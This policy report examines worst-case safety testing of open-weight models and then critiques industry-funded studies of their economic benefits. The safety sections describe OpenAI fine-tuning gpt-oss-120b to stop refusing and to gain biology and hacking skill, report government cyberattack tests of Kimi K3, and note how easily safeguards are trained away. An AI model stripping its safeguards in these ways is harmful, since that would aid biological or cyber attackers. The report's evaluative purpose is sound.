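OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), published with them, criticised earlier developers for measuring only how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. Its five authors, all at OpenAI, instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could and then tested the result.

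They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they produced versions that almost never refused requests and had extra training in biology or hacking. They did not release these versions.

The pass mark came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. No benchmark measures this directly, so OpenAI used several harmless or partly harmless substitutes and compared the model's scores with those of human experts. The table combines results from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the released models.

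| Biology test | Human standard | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% (approximate expert score) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above 63%, below 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average human) | Above |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published lab procedures | 42% (median expert); 54% (a higher expert standard) | Below both |
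| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The modified model beat at least one human standard on three of the five tests. It would have counted as High if OpenAI's rule required success on a majority of the tests, but not if it required success on all of them. OpenAI concluded that the model was below High but has never published its rule. The meaning of one standard is also unclear, because the paper describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of the 80th-percentile expert, while the model card calls it a consensus of experts.

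The results on cybersecurity were less ambiguous. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, which improved its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but a test can't show which models are more dangerous if they all score zero.

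Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their elicitation was limited. They had little training data, used fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also reported that this filtering had no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology, a result OpenAI had no commercial reason to publicise.

### The comparison with other open models

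OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open-weight models. It compared the modified model with three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It prompted the Chinese models in ways that avoided refusals, but did not modify them or give them the tools it gave gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the worst the Chinese models could do. The imbalance worked against OpenAI, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than a fair comparison might have.

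On most tests, at least one of the three already scored close to gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that the release would add little. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, both before and after modification. Experts wrote its questions from procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. This arguably made it the best available proxy for practical laboratory skill, and a more cautious company might have given it more weight. The paper gives no figure for how large a lead would count as a substantial advance.

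The baseline also changed during the study. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, tested the modified model for OpenAI and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model when SecureBio began. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out soon afterwards. OpenAI ran its own comparison with these newer models and described them as competitive with the modified gpt-oss. It was right to include them, since anyone could download them. But OpenAI alone provided the evidence that the advantage SecureBio had found over existing models no longer mattered.

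Among closed models, OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its own o3. In biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards. The modified gpt-oss matched o3 on average in SecureBio's tests and scored below it on most of OpenAI's. If o3's safeguards would stop some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than this comparison suggests.

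### What the outside reviewers could change

Three outside parties reviewed the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session. According to METR (2025), the test results it saw at that stage came from a rehearsal on a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

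OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six of those as urgent. Even if the other reviewers marked all five of theirs as urgent, the total would be 11, not 12, so OpenAI and METR must have counted differently.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA was reliable | Adopted; reran all models on a corrected version |
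| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Adopted |
| Separate refusals from genuine failures | Adopted |
| State what an attacker with few resources could do | Adopted |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability | Partly adopted, in METR's view |
| Give the model a better set-up, with repeated attempts, on every test | Declined; expected little gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria | Declined; said this would leave a major gap |
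| Count closed models' refusals as failures when comparing them with open ones | Declined; said closed models rarely refused these tasks |

Several of the adopted changes strengthened the study, but the last change OpenAI refused shows a limit of the whole approach. OpenAI was probably right that closed models would answer most of its test questions, because the questions were harmless. However, a criminal may want an open model specifically for requests that a closed one would refuse, and harmless substitute questions can't measure that advantage.

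The disagreement over criteria was more serious. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. One test might therefore decide whether a model counted as High. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. A private threshold may keep a company's own staff honest, but readers cannot check whether the company kept to it.

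METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared 11 weeks after the release. It says that the approval process did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did make it remove a passage comparing the draft paper with the published one, in the part about thresholds, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR disclosed the removal, so readers know what kind of information is missing, and better contracts for outside evaluators could prevent such cuts. (METR has an interest too, since it depends on companies for early access to models.)

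OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is much stronger than Meta's on modification, comparison and outside review. Its weakest point is the pass mark. The study went through peer review at the machine learning conference ICLR only after the weights had been public for months.

### What other developers have published

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues looked at the reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025, up to October. Only OpenAI reported testing modified versions before release. The reports from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not mention it. Six of the ten developers described some effort to keep harmful material out of the training data, in a few cases in no more than a sentence or two. An unreported test is not necessarily one that never happened,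 as the researchers note, but nobody outside can use its results. (Four of the 22 authors worked for the UK AI Security Institute and one for Hugging Face.)

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own website and paid service on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3*, the company promised a technical report with further details of the evaluations. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that the company published this report with the weights later that month. Early attention went mostly to benchmark scores, which measure how useful a model is and cannot replace a test of misuse. Nvidia, which hosts Kimi K3 for its customers, lists the model's scores in a summary but gives "Undisclosed" for its testing data and testing properties.

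Readers know that Meta judged Muse Spark Open to have passed its safety tests, but they can't apply any of the six checks until the company publishes its promised evaluation report.

### Government tests of Kimi

Government testers have produced some of the most useful evidence on the newest open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. In the other, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

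| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be a harder target.

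The comparison was closer to a test of the model as shipped than to a worst-case test. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards but used Kimi K3 as Moonshot hosted it, and they could run only some of their usual tests. They could not fine-tune Kimi K3 because its weights were not yet public. They also capped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so a model that needed more could run out before it finished.

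AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again after the weights came out, on the same basis as its July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. By December it had turned to a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released in October, with the weights following in November. AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the model performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it thought the December results broadly fitted this estimate.

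On one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, these results are compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. "Comparable" is a fair description, but the true rates on this network could differ widely in either direction.

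The set-up again did not completely favour either side. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools, that Mythos 5 ran without its safeguards and that Kimi ran as released. Kimi refused nothing, so removing its safeguards would probably have made little difference, though extra training in hacking might have made more. A successful attack cost about $42.

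These results also show how quickly a safety test can go out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI found that no model it tested could complete a simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different one, and the next version did so against better defences. A developer that cites an old test to support a new release should have to explain why the result still applies.

### The testers' own interests

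Neither institute sells AI models, but both have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies. CAISI framed its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as a contest between countries. It called the model the most capable Chinese one of its time and stressed that it still lagged behind leading American models. Two findings in the Kimi K3 report could be useful to Washington, because a large gap suggests that American companies are winning and weak safeguards strengthen the case for restricting Chinese models.

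Anyone can rerun ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed and made public. The comparison with American models is harder to repeat because the testers did not name the US models behind the 76% average (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Governments deserve criticism for leaving out the names, just as a developer would if it claimed to beat unnamed rivals.

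AISI has a different conflict of interest because it depends on closed-model companies for access before release, and testing Mythos 5 without its safeguards presumably required Anthropic's cooperation. Its importance within the British government also depends partly on ministers regarding AI as a security problem. But AISI acknowledged the benefits of open weights in the same post that reported Kimi's hacking ability, and it published estimates of how far open models lag, which both sides of the debate can use.

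### Can only the developer do this work?

Before release, developers are mostly right to say that nobody else has the access needed to test their models properly. OpenAI used private training tools, unpublished questions and a version of o3 that outsiders could not obtain. The claim that outsiders also lack the skill is less convincing, because SecureBio supplied tests that OpenAI did not have, METR's advice improved the study, and government institutes have built simulated networks more demanding than OpenAI's.

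Publishing a model's weights removes much of the access problem, but the hardware needed to use them varies widely. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many, so its weights would fill roughly 20 such chips even if similarly compressed. A well-funded laboratory could run Kimi K3, but training it further needs considerably more hardware. Many university groups could repeat OpenAI's public tests on gpt-oss but could not do a comparable worst-case study of Kimi K3.

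Small outfits can still do useful safety testing. Two weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out, Agarwal (2026) published an independent test of the model, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, together with his logs. He compared Moonshot's hosted version with the downloadable weights running on another company's machines, and ran the same tests on three other models. The comparison is useful because a developer's hosted product may have filters that the weights lack. However, only the hosted version used step-by-step reasoning, so any difference between the two could come from the reasoning, the filter or the host. A second round that changed one of these at a time would be more informative.

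Outside testers have already corrected developers and researchers on the related question of how well safeguards survive attempts to undo them. People who design these safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when others test them, the best last for only several hundred training steps. Examples and steps are not identical measures, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about any safeguard that only its inventor has tested.

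Even after a model is released, some major developers do not promise to refrain from legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and a few forbid or obstruct such tests. A developer may also keep its best test questions private, which prevents future models from learning the answers but also stops anyone else from repeating the test. As a compromise, the developer could give the questions to an outside body to run without publishing them.

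The main weakness of outside replication is that it comes after people have already copied the weights. Gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month. A failed replication can warn users and influence the next release, but it can't undo a release that has already happened. Developers could allow more time by first offering a model only through their own servers, or to selected testers. Moonshot left 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and its deadline for releasing the weights, which was just long enough for the two governments to publish a preliminary test. None of the developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported using a staged release for safety.

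### What current tests cannot show

Even an ideal version of OpenAI's study would leave much unknown. It modified the model in only one broad way, through further training, but Casper and colleagues list several others that can weaken safeguards or change what a model can do. Small choices in how to carry out each kind of modification can also change the result. Researchers have not agreed on which modifications every test should include, so a developer could choose ones that its model withstands and report a pass.

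Tests of what a model knows can mislead as well. A developer may remove dangerous biology from the training data and then show that the model answers questions about it badly. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with this gap could still answer such questions after researchers gave it a text containing the information. A person with the weights can connect the model to search tools or a library of papers, so a low score without those tools is weak evidence of what that person could do with them.

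METR noted another gap in OpenAI's study, which did not cover groups better funded than its imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively for legitimate work and then released the new weights. Someone with few resources could download that version and start from a much more capable model than the one OpenAI tested. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. Nobody tests more than a small fraction of them or has a reliable way to find out who is using them or for what.

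## Checking a study of economic benefit

The economic benefit of open-weight models is what people gain by using them, compared with what they would have gained from the next best alternative:

net benefit = (value with open models − cost of using them) − (value with the next best alternative − cost of using it)

Downloading the weights may be free, but a company still has to pay for machines, staff and security. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on a closed model and could do the same work with an open one. Hosting the open model would cost $45,000, staff time $30,000 and security checks $10,000, or $85,000 in all. The company would save $15,000, although an advertiser might put the saving at $100,000. If another closed model could do the job for $60,000, the open model would have no net benefit for this company, because it would cost $25,000 more than the best alternative.

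General forecasts about AI are of little use in valuing open models, because any gain that a closed model would also deliver appears in both halves of the formula and cancels out.

The right baseline for measuring benefit depends on the decision. If all open-weight models were banned, people would usually use closed ones instead. If one more model were not released, people would go on using the best open model they already have. Developers should use the same baseline for benefits as for risks. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little danger partly because similar open models were already available, and by that reasoning much of its value was already available too.

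Savings for customers are also not always gains for the economy. If a company pays $15,000 less by switching to an open model, some of that saving is lost income for the closed model's seller. That loss may not matter to a country that imports most of its AI, but a study of worldwide benefit should not count the whole $15,000 as new wealth.

### Four figures that changed meaning

Meta commissioned two of the best-known studies of the economic value of open source AI from the Linux Foundation. *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* appeared in May 2025. *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025) followed in October and covers the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, whose 21 members include the United States, Japan and China. By February 2026 the Foundation had also worked with Meta on reports about Latin America, Canada and India.

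The May and October reports mainly review other people's research, so readers can trace most of their large figures to earlier sources. Four of these figures had changed meaning by the time they reached the public.

| Figure | What it originally described | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| $3.8 trillion | Growth in the US economy from AI of all kinds | A gain across APEC from open source AI |
| $90–150 billion | The value of AI to the construction industry | The value of open source AI to that industry |
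| 3.5 times | Software spending in a world without open source software | The extra cost of closed AI models |
| "50%+" | The share of survey respondents who reported any fall in costs | The size of the fall |

All four changes made AI, or open AI in particular, look more valuable. Two came from journalists, one from Meta's advertising, and one from a misreading of a survey in the May report. Because these errors came from three different sources, their common direction doesn't show that anyone planned them.

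### The $3.8 trillion

In the body of their report, Hermansen and Sandberg cite a projection that higher labour productivity from AI will add $3.8 trillion to the gross domestic product of the United States by 2038. The projection does not separate open models from closed ones. On the summary page, they present the same number as an estimate that AI will boost the productivity of "some APEC economies" by up to that amount. This is literally true, since the United States is an APEC economy, but few readers would guess that the figure describes a single country.

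According to Tech Edition's *APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth* (2025), adopting open source AI could raise productivity in APEC economies by up to $3.8 trillion. The Foundation's head of research, Hilary Carter, who had presented early findings to APEC ministers, was more careful and credited the gains to AI in general. In *Open Source AI Is Powering a More Inclusive Digital Economy across APEC Economies* (2025), she then suggested that readers "overlay" the benefits of open source.

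The overlay does not produce an estimate. If AI will add $3.8 trillion and closed models alone would deliver 95% of it, open models would be responsible for $190 billion. If closed models would deliver all of it, open models would add nothing to the total, though they might still save their users money. The report gives no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

The wording also shifts between an annual gain and a cumulative one. A boost to GDP "by 2038" sounds like the gain in that year, while a gain "through 2038" sounds like the total over all the years until then. If the annual gain grew steadily from zero in 2025 to $3.8 trillion in 2038, the total would be about $27 trillion. If $3.8 trillion were the total, the same steady growth would put the gain in 2038 at only about $540 billion.

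Other figures in the report contain simpler errors. Hermansen and Sandberg give AI's potential value to South Korea as 654 billion won, or $476.3 billion. A dollar buys well over a thousand won, so the first figure should be 654 trillion. They also report that manufacturing will benefit more than any other sector in both countries, by $263.4 billion in South Korea and $54.8 billion in Japan. Japan's total is $1.1 trillion, so its largest sector would account for only 5% of the gain. They may have swapped the two countries' figures. Neither error helps Meta, but both suggest that nobody checked the figures closely before publication.

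### Construction, and the cost of life without open source

Meta's *New research*, an advertisement on the news site Axios, cites the May 2025 report for a list of what open source AI "creates". One item is a projected boost of $90 billion to $150 billion for the construction industry and $40 billion to $70 billion for agriculture. The construction figure is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate of what AI in general could be worth to the industry. A building company that planned its projects with a closed model would add as much to the total as one that used Llama, which the advertisement promotes.

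The "3.5 times" figure originally comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou about ordinary software such as programming languages and tools for building websites. They estimated that rewriting the most widely used open source software once would cost about $4 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that used it had to write its own version. Companies would then have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

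The larger estimate assumes that if open source software disappeared, thousands of companies would each rewrite the same programs. That is unlikely, because a few would write them and sell them to the rest. The true saving is probably between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of about 2,000. The method is even harder to apply to AI models, since companies can already buy closed ones at published prices and would not need to build their own.

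ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* nevertheless presented the figure as a comparison between closed and open AI, with users of closed models paying about 3.5 times as much for their software. The paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou contains no such comparison. Nagle found in later research that the price gap between closed and open models in mid-2025 was larger than that, but price is only part of the cost.

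The $8.8 trillion has travelled too. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025) attributed what seems to be the same figure, rounded to $9 trillion, to "new research from The Linux Foundation". (That article, from 26 June 2025, identifies Nagle as the Foundation's advising chief economist. The report published the month before had quoted him only as a Harvard professor, so any gap between the quotation and the appointment was short.)

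### Did AI cut costs by half?

The May 2025 report refers to "AI's 50%+ reduction in business unit costs", and Meta's advertisement repeats the claim. The source is a survey of 1,491 people that McKinsey ran in July 2024. McKinsey's *The state of AI* shows that the claim is based on a misreading of the survey.

McKinsey asked people whose organisations used generative AI in a particular function, such as human resources, whether it had changed costs there over the past year. The chart shows the percentage of respondents who reported a decrease of any size. It was 61% for supply chains, 58% for service operations, 56% for both human resources and corporate finance, 52% for software engineering, 51% for legal and compliance work, 47% for marketing and 43% for the remaining three functions. McKinsey's *Gen AI's ROI* describes the matching revenue chart in words and confirms that its bars show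 percentages of respondents.

The survey could not have found a 50% reduction, because the largest decrease respondents could choose was 20% or more. Most respondents who reported savings appear to have chosen the lowest band, 10% or less. If typical savings in the three bands were 5%, 15% and 25%, and everyone else saved nothing, average costs fell by about 6% in supply chains, the function where the most respondents reported savings. Even 6% may be too high, since some respondents' costs may have risen.

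More than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their whole organisation's operating profit. Two years later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* noted that most organisations had "yet to see significant results" from their spending.

The survey is also less reassuring about jobs than Meta's advertisement, which cites a finding that 95% of hiring managers did not plan to cut staff because of AI. Among McKinsey's respondents, 31% expected generative AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next three years and 19% expected it to grow. McKinsey also found that cutting staff was one of the changes most strongly linked to higher profits from AI. The two findings about staffing plans come from different people answering different questions, so both may be right. But the advertisement mentions the savings without mentioning that some of them came from job cuts.

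McKinsey's question about costs did not distinguish between open and closed AI, so even a correct reading of the answers would not show how the two differ.

### What the reports found out for themselves

The Foundation's own surveys are more relevant, but they mostly measure use and opinion. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) highlights that 89% of organisations with AI use open source AI "in some form", and that two thirds of those surveyed believe it is cheaper to deploy than closed AI. Their beliefs about cost are useful to know, but they can't replace evidence from companies' accounts.

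The 89% figure covers any organisation that, as Hermansen and Sandberg put it, has some form of open source technology in its AI systems. That would include a company that builds its products on OpenAI's models and uses a free programming library to connect to them. The share using open models is lower, at nearly two thirds. In another Foundation survey, only 37% of organisations in the United States and Canada and 33% in the Asia-Pacific region reported using open source software for AI at all. The surveys asked different people different questions, which probably explains much of the gap, but the APEC report gives all these figures without reconciling them.

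The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that 76% of Indian start-ups use open source AI. To estimate the economic benefit from this figure, a researcher would have to find out what those start-ups would have used instead and how much worse off they would have been.

Both the May and October reports admit that the benefits of open source AI are little studied. Hermansen and Sandberg write that they can "extrapolate" from ordinary open source software because there are no studies for APEC, and they recommend more quantitative research. This describes the evidence fairly, but it appears well inside a report whose summary page is full of large numbers, and none of the four retold figures was accompanied by this caveat.

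Meta's interests also influenced what the APEC report covers. The report leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia because, according to a footnote, these are places "where Meta's open source technologies are not available". The report discloses this clearly, but the reason has nothing to do with economics. A study of open source AI in the region would normally include China, which produces most of the leading open models, and might find that many of the benefits come from Meta's competitors.

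Meta also supplied the text of most of the case studies, which the report's editors then revised for consistency of style. Some of the evidence in the main text also comes from Meta. For example, the report cites a page on Meta's website for the claim that a Vietnamese legal assistant, built on an open model, reduced workload by 30% in just over a year. Carter's article repeated the figure and described this and a similar tool in Singapore as proof that open source AI already serves the public. The claim may be accurate, but the report does not explain whose workload fell or how anyone measured it, and a closed model might have achieved the same reduction.

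### The argument over "open source"

Most of the public criticism of the May 2025 report concerned its terminology. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, told ITPro that Llama is not open source under any definition, because its licence restricts some commercial use. She complained that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged this, though she also thought Llama was a step in the right direction. Earlier that year, the Open Source Initiative had accused Meta of "falsely promoting Llama as open source", a practice critics call open washing.

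Brock pointed out that the label has legal consequences, since the European Union exempts open source AI from some of its rules. The label also affects the economics. Hermansen and Sandberg define open models as those released under permissive licences that allow anyone to use, study, modify and redistribute them. A model with Llama's commercial restrictions does not clearly meet that definition, yet the report uses Llama projects as examples. Such restrictions also weaken the case for extrapolating from ordinary open source software, which companies can rely on partly because its licence lets them use it for any purpose, however large they grow.

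Llama may have saved some users money even if the criticism is right. A small company well below the licence's commercial threshold may benefit from free weights whatever people call them. Critics who wanted to challenge the economic claims would have done better to examine the McKinsey survey.

Journalists noticed who had paid for the study. Jackson (2025), in *Open Source AI*, for example, put Meta's backing in the headline and mentioned the dispute over Llama. Readers knew to be sceptical, but knowing the sponsor would not have helped them identify which numbers were wrong.

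### A stronger study

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, came much closer to measuring the right quantity. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. They recorded each model's price and the number of tokens it processed between May and September 2025, then matched the models to their scores on four tests of ability.

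Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. When a closed model set a new record on that test in the first half of 2025, an open model took 13 weeks on average to match it, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

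The low prices come largely from competition. Anyone can host an open model, and 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Closed models sometimes have several hosts, but the hosts tend to charge the same price, which suggests that the developer sets it.

For each week, Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored worse on a given test than an open model, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. Switching in all such cases would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by between 57% and 80%, depending on the test and the method of choosing a replacement, with a middle estimate of 70.6%.

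To estimate savings for the whole market, they applied that percentage to total 2025 spending on models through such connections, which they put at $35.1 billion. The result was the headline figure of $24.8 billion in unrealised savings. Other estimates of the market's size gave savings of up to $48.3 billion.

They also asked the opposite question, which was how much more people would pay if open models did not exist and their users had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The answer received much less attention.

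| Question | Nagle and Yue's answer for 2025 |
|---|---|
| What could customers save by leaving closed models for cheaper and better open ones? | $24.8 billion (range: $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion) |
| What did customers already save because open models existed? | $350 million to $1.23 billion |

The second question is the one in the formula at the start of this section, and its answer is at most a twentieth of $24.8 billion. It is smaller partly because people did not use open models much, and partly because many open models had cheap closed rivals, such as the smaller versions of Google's Gemini. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could have saved some of the $24.8 billion by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one. That part of the saving has little to do with openness.

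### What the $24.8 billion assumes

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that the figure covers only price and test scores. They list many other reasons why a customer might prefer a closed model, including the cost of adapting software, legal protection from an established supplier and worries about security. Some customers may not know about the alternatives, or may wrongly believe that an open model exposes their data. The $24.8 billion therefore includes savings that customers miss through mistakes better information could correct, as well as savings they forgo for sensible reasons that the data don't capture. If customers spent $10 billion in staff time on switching, for example, the net saving would be $14.8 billion in the first year.

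The study's conclusion depends heavily on whether its tests measure what customers wanted. In one week in September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million of the $4.2 million that the leading closed-model companies took through OpenRouter. Two of its Claude Sonnet models and Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, were among the models that looked like bad buys. The study's only programming test used short problems from coding competitions. If a programmer paid more for a model that could work with a large existing program, the extra spending would have seemed wasteful by that test.

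The calculation also assumes that the replacement model would use the same number of tokens, but models differ a good deal in how many they generate before answering. Switching to an open model that costs half as much per token saves nothing if it needs twice as many tokens.

OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of the market, and its customers are unusual because they signed up for a service that makes switching between models easy. Nagle and Yue argue that these customers are probably keener on open models than most, so the wider market must be missing even larger savings. Their argument is plausible when applied to how often people choose closed models, but less convincing when applied to prices, because large customers who buy directly from a developer may negotiate discounts that OpenRouter's data would not show.

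The size of the market is uncertain too. The $35.1 billion comes from a survey-based estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year, which the researchers extended to the full year by assuming rapid exponential growth. If spending in the second half had only matched the first, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the potential saving about $12 billion. Those figures are probably too low because the market was growing quickly, but much of the headline figure depends on a forecast.

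The estimates, including the smaller one, also leave out several benefits of open models. The data do not cover people who run open models on their own machines, models that companies have fine-tuned for their own purposes, or anything other developers learned from published weights. Competition from open models probably also holds down the price of closed ones, which would benefit customers who never use an open model. If open models had reduced closed-model prices by 5%, customers in a $35.1 billion market would have saved about $1.8 billion, more than the entire measured benefit. Nobody has yet shown how large this effect is.

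### Who stood behind it

The paper's first page lists Nagle's affiliations as MIT and the Linux Foundation, and Yue's as Georgia Tech. The acknowledgements mention colleagues but no funder. The Foundation and the companies that fund its work have an interest in showing that open models are valuable. Investors in OpenRouter, which supplied the data, include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures. Menlo also produced the market estimate behind the $24.8 billion figure, and Andreessen Horowitz later signed Nvidia's open letter in favour of open weights.

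Despite these ties, the study deserves more weight than the reports that Meta commissioned. Nagle and Yue describe their method in enough detail for a critic to change an assumption and recalculate the result. Their estimate of the existing benefit is low, which an advocate for open models is unlikely to have wanted. They also say that they count any model with published weights as open, even if its licence is not truly open source, so readers know what the figures cover.

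The larger number was still more widely repeated. Nagle presented the study on the Foundation's website in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), one day after the date on the draft. MIT Sloan reported that a better allocation of demand could save the global AI economy about $25 billion a year, and ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* cited billions in potential savings. These accounts are accurate but incomplete. A policymaker who quotes them should add that customers had not saved this money, and that the study does not show how much of it they realistically could save.

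The figures are also from the summer of 2025. Prices and models have changed a great deal since then, so the method would be more useful if someone repeated it with current data.

### Two more claims to handle with care

The ITPro article that reported the "3.5 times" figure also cited a survey by IBM and the polling company Morning Consult. ITPro wrote that more than half of the companies with open source AI tools "are more likely" to earn a positive return, which makes little sense as a statistic. According to IBM's own announcement, 51% of the companies that used these tools reported a positive return, compared with 41% of those that did not.

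Even if the gap of ten percentage points is real, openness may not have caused it. Companies that use open source tools may have more skilled programmers or may have started with AI earlier, and either would improve their returns. The survey also relied on respondents' judgement of whether their investment had paid off. IBM releases open-weight models and sells services to companies that use them, so it had a reason to publicise this comparison. A better study would follow similar companies over time, or at least compare companies of the same size, in the same industry and with the same experience of AI.

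The other claim is that 80% of developers who use open AI tools use Chinese ones. It seems to have started as a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, though people often attribute it to research by the firm. In August 2025 he told *The Economist* that if a start-up pitched with an open model, there was about an 80% chance that the model was Chinese. He later explained that only 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models, which would mean that roughly 16% to 24% of all start-ups used Chinese ones.

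Casado sees many start-ups, so his impression has some value. But he was describing companies seeking money from one American investor, and he did not publish a sample or a count. His firm also invests in American AI companies that would benefit if the US government supported domestic open models. In a policy paper, the figure is best described as an investor's estimate from 2025, with the qualifier "of those using open models" included.

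## How governments have weighed industry-funded evidence

Officials can always ask who paid for a study, but few rules require anyone to tell them. Existing rules mostly cover advisers and leave out the studies they base their advice on.

### What officials can require people to disclose

The U.S. House of Representatives has a disclosure rule, usually called Truth in Testimony, for witnesses who do not speak for a government. They must submit a CV and disclose any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government money related to the subject of the hearing that they, or an organisation they represent, received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in the subject. An earlier form (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) required only the CV and the disclosure of government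 money.

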